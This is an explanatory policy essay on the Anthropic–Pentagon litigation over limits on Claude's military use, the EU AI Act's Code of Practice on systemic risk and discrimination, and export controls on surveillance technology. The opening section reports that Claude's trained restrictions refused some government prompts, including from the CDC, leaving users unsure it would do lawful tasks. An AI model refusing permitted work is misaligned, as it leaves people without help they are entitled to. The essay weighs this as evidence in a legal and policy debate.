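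Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one such incident, in which the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

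| Question | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
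| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review designations under Section 4713, so Lin could not have overturned that designation. The government relied on the same distinction, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it cannot make those contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

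The courts' accounts of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on Hegseth's post about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. A government can object both to a company's refusal of a contract term and to its public criticism, but the judges disagreed about which objection led to the designation.

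On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

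Critics of the ruling also worry about other suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested a different purpose. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

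### Why the Pentagon wanted every lawful use

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and judges can forbid a practice, but none of them chose Amodei. If one supplier refuses to help with surveillance today, another might later refuse to help defend an ally its owner dislikes. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that new technology carries competing risks, but wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

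Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to plan an operation around that call. The two sides could also disagree about whether an exception was needed at all, because "mass surveillance" has no exact boundary.

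Anthropic's conduct gave some support to this concern. One of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin saw no evidence that anyone had tried to stop it. Restrictions trained into a model add to the uncertainty, because users may learn what it refuses only by asking. The Pentagon tests each new version on tasks similar to its intended uses before deploying it. This should catch many refusals, but probably not those in situations nobody thought to test.

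The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, it was fighting over who sets limits on Claude's use, since these limits would have restricted it little in practice.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier but weaker reasons for labeling Anthropic a security risk. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic offered to help it do so. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government replied that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin thought existing rules could address it, and noted that Michael's risk assessment had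 not raised the problem.

### Why Anthropic kept its limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. This is close to an engineer's warning about a product, and better models could eventually make it obsolete.

The argument about surveillance would get stronger as models improve. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's movements, contacts and purchases from data the government already holds lawfully. At 2,000 working hours a year, profiling 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts a year. Nobody needed a law against this while it was impractical. If a model can do the work cheaply, the same searches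 may remain legal but lose the practical limit that protected people, and a promise to stay within the law will not restore that limit.

The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, make a related argument. They describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect, and warn that using AI tools on it can invade privacy, discourage speech and make discriminatory profiling easier. They consider existing law inadequate. The EFF also backed Anthropic. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, applauds Lin's decision but notes that it left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are themselves protected speech. He is concerned about both Anthropic's treatment and the legal system people have to live under.

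If the law is inadequate, the lasting remedy is a better statute, which could bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought and let people sue if officials profiled them unlawfully. It would also meet the government's democratic objection, because elected representatives would have set the limit. Defenders of Anthropic's terms can reply that Congress may take years to act, and that a president who benefits from a gap in the law can veto a bill to close it. Until then, a contract may be the only limit, which is a reasonable argument for letting companies refuse but not for relying on them to do so.

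### What rival developers accepted

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised the same concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused them of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had accepted. The Northern District of California order does not quote any rival's contract. It establishes what the Pentagon demanded from suppliers, but not whether any of them obtained useful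 protections alongside the clause.

A clause forbidding *unlawful* surveillance would add little to "any lawful use". A safety layer that could refuse a lawful order would be a real restriction, but it would also create the same uncertainty that the D.C. Circuit held against Claude. The layer would offer little protection against the Pentagon if the Pentagon could switch it off. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so a company's willingness to sign does not show that its staff agreed.

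### How far a supplier's refusal can protect people

Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public and avoided giving up the two limits. Outside groups, including 149 former judges and former national security officials, then filed fifteen briefs in the D.C. Circuit case. But if a rival accepts every lawful use, Anthropic's refusal may change only whose model is used for surveillance.

Even while the limits were in force, their promise against mass surveillance covered only Americans. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept its word, and someone under surveillance would probably never have learned that the promise existed. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and it could give up these two limits if its leadership or finances changed.

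Refusing can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. A start-up with one large government customer might have to sign.

The dispute is better evidence about bargaining power than about surveillance. Neither court found that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance or planned to, so the case is not evidence of how often governments misuse AI. It also involved only one administration, whose president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and others might negotiate differently.

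The same administration was much more accommodating about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In April, while the lawsuits continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. This fits the idea that governments accept controls on outsiders more readily than controls on themselves. But the restricted release also gave these agencies a tool they wanted before most others could get it, which may explain their cooperation just as well.

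## Can one law hold both? The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to governments as well as companies, and its aims include protecting safety and fundamental rights. It has two sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, which are products with a purpose such as ranking job applicants, and its requirements depend on what people use the system for. The second covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many systems. The strictest requirements in this second set depend on how capable a model is. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model may have to follow both sets of rules.

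### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Nobody may use AI to predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, or to build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use it to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only to look for particular people, such as kidnap victims or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. The Metropolitan Police's deployments in crime hotspots, with their long watch lists, would be hard to fit within those limits.

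Breaking these bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for the developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3%. On paper, the Act punishes some rights violations more heavily than a failure to test for bioweapons risk.

The Act allows other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Similar duties apply to AI used as a safety part in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

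Under Article 27, some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It would apply to a benefits office that used AI to decide whose payments to stop, but generally not to a private employer that used AI to reject job applicants.

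### The exemption for national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the legislators had little choice. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, if an intelligence agency's system also helps the police with ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use.

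The Act's protection for protesters on the hypothetical watch list therefore depends on who compiles the list and why. A system that profiles them for a criminal investigation is probably high-risk. If a security service compiles the same list solely to protect national security, the Act does not apply. The protesters could still rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but they would lose the checks the Act requires before a system is used, and they could sue only after finding out about the list.

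The exemption also excludes some catastrophic dangers from the Act. An autonomous weapon is exempt however many people it could kill, because the exemption depends on the user's purpose and not on the kind of harm.

### Models above 10^25 operations

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would do that many in less than twelve days. A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

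Under Article 55, developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties begin before anyone has misused the model, as catastrophe framing would recommend.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers more than catastrophe, though. A systemic risk can arise from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much of the later argument about discrimination concerned how to read "fundamental rights" and "specific" together.

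### Discrimination in the drafts of the Code

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio; Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the definition of misuse used above; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

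The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), from 14 November, named six systemic risks that every signatory would have to address: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination". Surveillance appeared only as an example of a further risk that companies "may" identify. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), one of the groups that later backed Anthropic in court, still complained that the draft dealt with bias last and "quite narrowly" (CDT, 2024).

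The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, still included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. Some later accounts wrongly report that discrimination became optional in this draft. They may be confusing this list with a separate one of additional risks "for consideration", which included surveillance and other threats to fundamental rights.

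The second draft also excluded intentional misuse from its discrimination category. The category would have covered a hiring model that unintentionally rejected women, but not an employer's deliberate use of a model to reject them. The drafters treated discrimination as a fault in the model, while their entries on weapons and cyberattacks were largely about malicious users.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, also dates the change to this draft. The final Code (10 July 2025), whose text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*,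 strengthened the wording on rights but did not return discrimination to the mandatory list.

| Version | Discrimination | Surveillance and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Always a systemic risk | Companies may add them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Always a systemic risk, if illegal and unintended | Companies must consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For "potential consideration" | Privacy for "potential consideration"; surveillance no longer named |
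| Final Code, July 2025 | Companies must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | The same for privacy; surveillance not named |

### How Appendix 1 sorts the risks

Under the final Code, a signatory first compiles a list of risks its model could pose. Appendix 1 gives five types to draw on: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression, so a company that considered none of them would not be following the Code.

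The company then examines each risk and decides which are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Features such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm also count in favour but are not required. Advocates of a short list give similar reasons for putting catastrophe first.

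Four risks skip this selection, because every signatory has to treat them as systemic:

- CBRN attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, then assess the risk again. The same process applies to any other risk the company identifies as systemic, although it may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

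A signatory must therefore always assess whether its model could help the lone attacker make a pathogen. It could accept that the watch list puts privacy at risk and still conclude that the risk is not systemic, since much weaker models can sort posts and match names. It could reach the same conclusion about a biased hiring tool. Surveillance would be more likely to qualify as a systemic risk if, for example, only the newest models could investigate everyone in a city without human help.

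There is a good argument for requiring specificity. Restricting the newest model does little to protect the protesters if a police contractor can do the same work with an older model that anyone can download. The developers of the newest models are also best placed to control risks specific to those models.

The argument is weaker for discrimination, because a model can do widespread harm without any new ability. Suppose 1,000 employers each use a biased model to assess 1,000 applicants a year, and it wrongly rejects 1% of them. That is 10,000 people a year. An older model with the same bias but only ten customers would wrongly reject 100. The greater harm comes from the number of customers. The Act's definition mentions reach, but reach alone does not make a risk "specific" to advanced capabilities.

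CDT also disputes the assumption that bias is unrelated to capability. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If this holds for current models, some discrimination gets worse as models grow, which would meet one of the Code's supporting criteria, that a risk increases with capability. It is less clear that this would satisfy the essential requirement, since smaller models were prejudiced too.

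The final Code keeps manipulation as one of its four mandatory risks and justifies this partly by the danger to democracy and fundamental rights, including the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. Manipulation need not kill anyone, so potential death tolls alone don't explain the list. A better explanation for including manipulation but not discrimination is that more capable models may become much more persuasive, whereas even weak models can discriminate.

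### Do other laws cover the rest?

The drafters explained in the third draft that they considered some of the risks they had removed serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws could address them better. They named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This fits the argument that deployers know more about a particular use than developers do. A bank can compare its own loan decisions across groups of customers, which the model's developer usually cannot.

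CDT replied that each of these laws leaves a gap:

- The AI Act's rules for systems do not impose the same duties on the developer of the underlying model. A product built on a very capable model may not be high-risk at all, and a supplier's duty to manage risks covers only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information.
- Regulators still have to work out case by case how the GDPR applies to a trained model.
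- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

This reply is most persuasive about products built on someone else's model. A small company that builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model can test the tool's recommendations and change supplier if they are biased, but it probably cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data. South Wales Police had the same difficulty with their facial recognition supplier. CDT noted that the third draft required developers to document some checks of their data for bias, but not to share them with the companies that build products on their models.

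But the drafters' argument also has legal support. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office for discriminatory processing without needing any rules on general-purpose models. Such a case can proceed whether or not the discrimination is related to advanced capabilities. It comes after the harm, though, while Article 55 is meant to make developers look for risks in advance.

Eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also objected in a letter to the Commission. They included Brando Benifei, who led the work in Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. They insisted that they had never agreed to make it voluntary for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether it poses systemic risk, and if it does, its developer must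 assess all systemic risks, including those to rights.

The Act's wording supports both sides. The politicians could point to the definition's reference to fundamental rights, and to recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the drafters took that condition from the Act. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The final Code's compromise is therefore a defensible reading, although it leaves the first decision about discrimination to companies with an interest in keeping the list of risks short.

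Outside checks may not correct that decision. CDT pointed out that under the third draft, independent assessors had to examine only the risks a company had already selected. The final Code requires signatories to report their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office. The Office could challenge an omission, but it would need staff who understand discrimination as well as weapons. In their statement on the final text, the chairs recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

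### Pressure to win signatures

The Code is voluntary, so its drafters had a reason to write something that companies would sign. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code". The warning refers to a letter from the Act's negotiators published on 25 March, so it predates the final text. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reports that an unnamed participant said requirements on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. That single remark is weak evidence of why the drafters changed the list.

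The drafters' reliance on company practice is easier to see. The civil society letter quotes the argument that the Code should make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. It also says that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. The Ada Lovelace Institute's assessment of a draft also found that the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices and would work more as "a useful compliance tool" than as a way to raise standards.

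Copying those frameworks would carry their omissions into the Code even if no lobbyist had mentioned discrimination. Developers already had thresholds and tests for weapons and cyberattacks that drafters working to a deadline could use, but they had no comparable thresholds for bias or surveillance. Catastrophe framing probably influenced the Code most clearly through the tests that companies had already chosen to develop.

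The companies did not get everything they might have wanted. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but three months later the final Code included manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. By the end of July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a chronology of the process. Developers then wrote or adapted safety frameworks to comply.

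The chairs also wanted these rules to cover few companies. Their statement said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass 10^25 operations. They suggested raising the threshold or using other measures of capability. This would help with bioweapons by directing scarce staff to the most dangerous models, but it could weaken protection against discrimination by exempting a cheap, less capable model that thousands of employers use.

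### The 2026 amendment

The drafters' answer on discrimination depended heavily on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which had not yet begun to apply. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act, including its timetable, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states adopted an amended version as Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to start.

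| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First Article 5 bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement against those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
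| High-risk products in Annex I | August 2027 | August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an online guide, puts the delays at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Article 27's impact assessments are delayed along with the Annex III duties, as Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026) predicted before the amendment passed. A benefits office can therefore start using a high-risk system in 2026 without the assessment the original timetable would have required.

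The amendment also strengthened some protections. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends permission to process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to suppliers of high-risk systems. Deployers and suppliers of other AI systems and models can now use it too, subject to safeguards. This addresses a problem like the one in South Wales, where the police lacked such data when they checked for bias.

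The most important addition is the ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppliers may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, unless the latter has adequate safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse requests. The safeguards must account for users who try to get round them. The ban covers users only if they set out to make the material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's start date, so it is too early to judge its effect.

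This rule targets a rights violation, but it applies before sale and requires suppliers to anticipate malicious users, much as companies do for bioweapons. Legislators can therefore require early controls against a rights harm when the forbidden output is easy to describe. A similar rule for the watch list would be harder to write, because a list of names looks much the same whether police are looking for kidnappers or peaceful protesters.

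It also partly supports the Code's drafters. They had never put intimate images or child abuse material on the mandatory list, and in the third draft they argued that other rules could deal better with some serious risks. Sixteen months later, legislators added such a rule for this material. But the same legislation postponed the rules the drafters had relied on to address discrimination.

### Late standards, industry pressure or framing?

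The official explanation for the delays is that the technical standards that show suppliers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems. Parliament and the Council wrote that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The range of rules they postponed supports this explanation. The delay covers hiring and policing, but also critical infrastructure and the safety parts of products, where a failure could kill people. Legislators who cared more about physical danger than about rights would have had little reason to postpone the rules for infrastructure and product safety.

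The original timetable also counts against framing as the main cause. The first bans on rights violations applied six months before any duties for general-purpose models. High-risk duties under Annex III and enforcement against model developers were both due to begin in August 2026, until the amendment gave them different dates.

But late standards do not fully explain the decision to postpone. Suppliers can comply with the Act without harmonised standards, though with less certainty that regulators will be satisfied. Legislators could have kept the deadline and told regulators to be lenient at first, so their choice also reflected the weight they gave to costs for business. The amendment's text cites consultations with stakeholders. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main dispute that held up agreement in April concerned the product laws in Annex I. That looks more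 like a dispute about industrial regulation than about whether catastrophe matters more than discrimination.

Framing probably had an indirect effect on which rules were ready. The Code's drafters took nine months to write rules for a handful of developers, many of which already had safety frameworks. The standards for high-risk systems have to work for schools, banks, police forces and manufacturers, and no small group of companies had already agreed on how to test for discrimination in all of them. Earlier investment in such tests might have shortened the delay, although the variety of uses would still have slowed the work.

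Until December 2027, people who suffer discrimination from a high-risk system have to rely mainly on the GDPR, equality law and the courts. The Commission can already fine a developer that neglects the bioweapons risk of its model.

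## Can rights harms be put on an export list?

The AI Act restricts how police in the EU may use facial recognition, but a European company may want to sell the same system to police in a country without such a law. Export controls determine whether it can, because they let a government decide what may leave its territory and who may receive it. Governments developed these controls to keep weapons from their enemies, so they suit catastrophe framing. They are harder to apply to surveillance, because the buyer is usually a recognised government and the product may be one that shops and phone makers also use.

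### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

Most export controls start from a list. Each entry describes an item by its technical features, such as the speed of a chip, so that a company can work out whether its product needs a licence. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) say an exporter should have to tell the licensing office what the item is and can do, who is buying it, who will use it and for what. Officials can refuse the licence or grant it on conditions that limit how the buyer uses the item.

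No list covers everything, so many countries also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. An ordinary engine might need one, for example, if it is going to an army under an arms embargo.

Most entries come from four international groups of governments. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group with nuclear ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime with missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or security uses. It replaced COCOM, which Western governments had used to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members must still maintain controls as rigorous as those of the COCOM countries.

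Wassenaar's 42 members are supposed to add an item to the dual-use list only if it is a key element in building or improving military capabilities. They decide by consensus, but their decisions are not legally binding and each government issues its own licences. The members include Russia but not China or Israel.

Governments that distrust each other can still agree to restrict weapons, because any of them might be the target. Surveillance exports mostly endanger people the buyer governs, so the exporting government has less reason to give up the sale. Wassenaar's guidance recommends that governments exporting conventional weapons consider whether the buyer might use them to suppress human rights, but it has no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items.

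### Spyware joins the list

Rights harms reached the Wassenaar list through spyware, software that secretly monitors a phone or computer. After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and researchers reported that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments that used them against their critics. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) gives several examples. In 2012 researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used European spyware against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the French company Amesys for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. The executives deny the charges.

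In 2012, Wassenaar's members listed equipment for intercepting mobile phone traffic. The next year they added systems that search and analyse internet traffic across a whole network, and systems that create, control or deliver "intrusion software". Intrusion software is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device.

The entry for network surveillance caused little trouble, but security researchers objected strongly to the one for intrusion software, because defenders need similar tools. A bank may hire penetration testers to break into its network and find the weak points. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to send the company working attack code to prove it. If sending the code requires a licence, the flaw may stay unfixed while officials consider the application.

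The United States proposed rules to implement the entries in 2015 and withdrew them the same year. It then went back to Wassenaar, where members agreed to changes in 2016 and 2017 that exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) recounts that the United States adopted the amended controls only in 2021, eight years after the original decision. For several of those years, concerns about cybersecurity overshadowed concerns about human rights in the American debate.

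The exemptions helped because they depend on what the sender is doing, which a technical description of the software cannot capture. But members did not explicitly exempt penetration testing tools, and Bromley and Maletta found signs that some governments use the entry to control advanced ones.

In 2019 members added police software for analysing intercepted communications and tools for bypassing the locks on seized devices. By then the list had five categories of surveillance tool. Bromley and Maletta consider these tools more "single-use" than dual-use, since companies build them only for police and intelligence agencies. This made them comparatively easy to list. But few of their features depend on AI, and the AI systems that worry rights advocates tend to have a wider range of customers.

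### The EU's catch-all for covert surveillance

The EU rewrote its export law in 2021, as Regulation 2021/821, partly because members of the European Parliament thought Wassenaar's list left gaps. Article 5, a catch-all, requires a licence to export unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" if the buyer may intend to use them for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. This is about as close as export law comes to rights framing, since the test has no threshold for casualties or damage and does not mention military power.

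The catch-all has two main triggers. The licensing office can tell a company that it needs a licence, or a company that learns of a risk through its own checks has to tell the office. The second depends on a company reporting information that could lose it a sale. Germany's export office warns companies not to ignore obvious signs, on the principle that "passivity does not protect", but the regulation does not require them to search for risks.

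Article 5 also applies to fewer products than its wording about repression suggests. A cyber-surveillance item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines, surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it, and covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the product's design.

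Suppose the police contractor in the watch-list case works for a foreign force and uses a general language model to sort protesters' posts. The protesters may not expect this, and the purpose may well be repression. But Article 5 would probably not apply to the model, because its developer did not design it mainly for covert surveillance. It might apply to a separate product built around the model to secretly profile dissidents.

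A similar problem already affects less advanced tools. The Swedish company MSAB makes devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that they may fall outside the controls because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. A person usually knows when the police have taken their phone. Trade data show that MSAB has exported devices to India every year since 2023, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used them against dissidents.

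Governments have made little use of the catch-all. Bromley and Maletta wrote in September 2025 that there were no reports of an office or a company triggering it. The regulation also lets member states automatically require licences for unlisted surveillance items, and five had done so by October 2024. The catch-all could still have led some companies to drop sales, which would leave no record.

### Facial recognition as a test case

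Facial recognition is a harder case than spyware because it is widely used for ordinary purposes as well as widely abused. In November 2025 SIPRI published a separate study of whether export controls could cover it. People use the technology to unlock phones and cars and to prove their identity to a bank. China's police use it to search crowds, and critics say it has helped the state repress the Uyghur minority. The Israeli military has used it at checkpoints in the West Bank and in Gaza. In 2023 the US Army reportedly signed a contract to put it on small drones.

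When the European Commission began drafting the new regulation, it proposed including "biometrics" in the definition of cyber-surveillance, which would have allowed controls on exports of facial recognition. Industry and member states worried about the effect on European companies, and the word was left out of the final text.

Whether the catch-all applies to facial recognition software depends heavily on where the images come from. SIPRI explains that the Commission's guidelines exclude ordinary surveillance cameras, so the catch-all does not apply to software that uses images from openly installed cameras. It might apply to software that matches faces in data extracted from phones or networks. Human Rights Watch points out that the guidelines also list facial recognition and video surveillance among the unlisted technologies that may call for vigilance, which could reasonably confuse an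 exporter. Whether a camera is visible also has little to do with the harm, because a protester who can see it may still go to prison, and visible cameras may deter more people from protesting than hidden ones.

The United States has restricted some exports of police equipment on human rights grounds since the 1970s, without waiting for international agreement. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a control on facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", together with their software and components. It said AI had made it cheaper and faster to draw conclusions about people on a large scale, and that foreign police and security services could use this for repression. The department took comments until September 2024, but SIPRI found no evidence that it adopted the control.

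The proposed wording would have left out the software that unlocks a phone. It would have been harder to apply to a product such as BioSurveillance NEXT, which Herta markets for identifying people in crowds. Herta offers it to governments and police, but also to shops, sports venues and public transport. A licensing office would have had to decide whether a system that can find a banned football fan in a stadium is "specially designed" for mass surveillance. Deciding that it is would have meant requiring licences for sales to stadiums abroad, while deciding that it isn't would have let a secret police force buy the stadium version without one.

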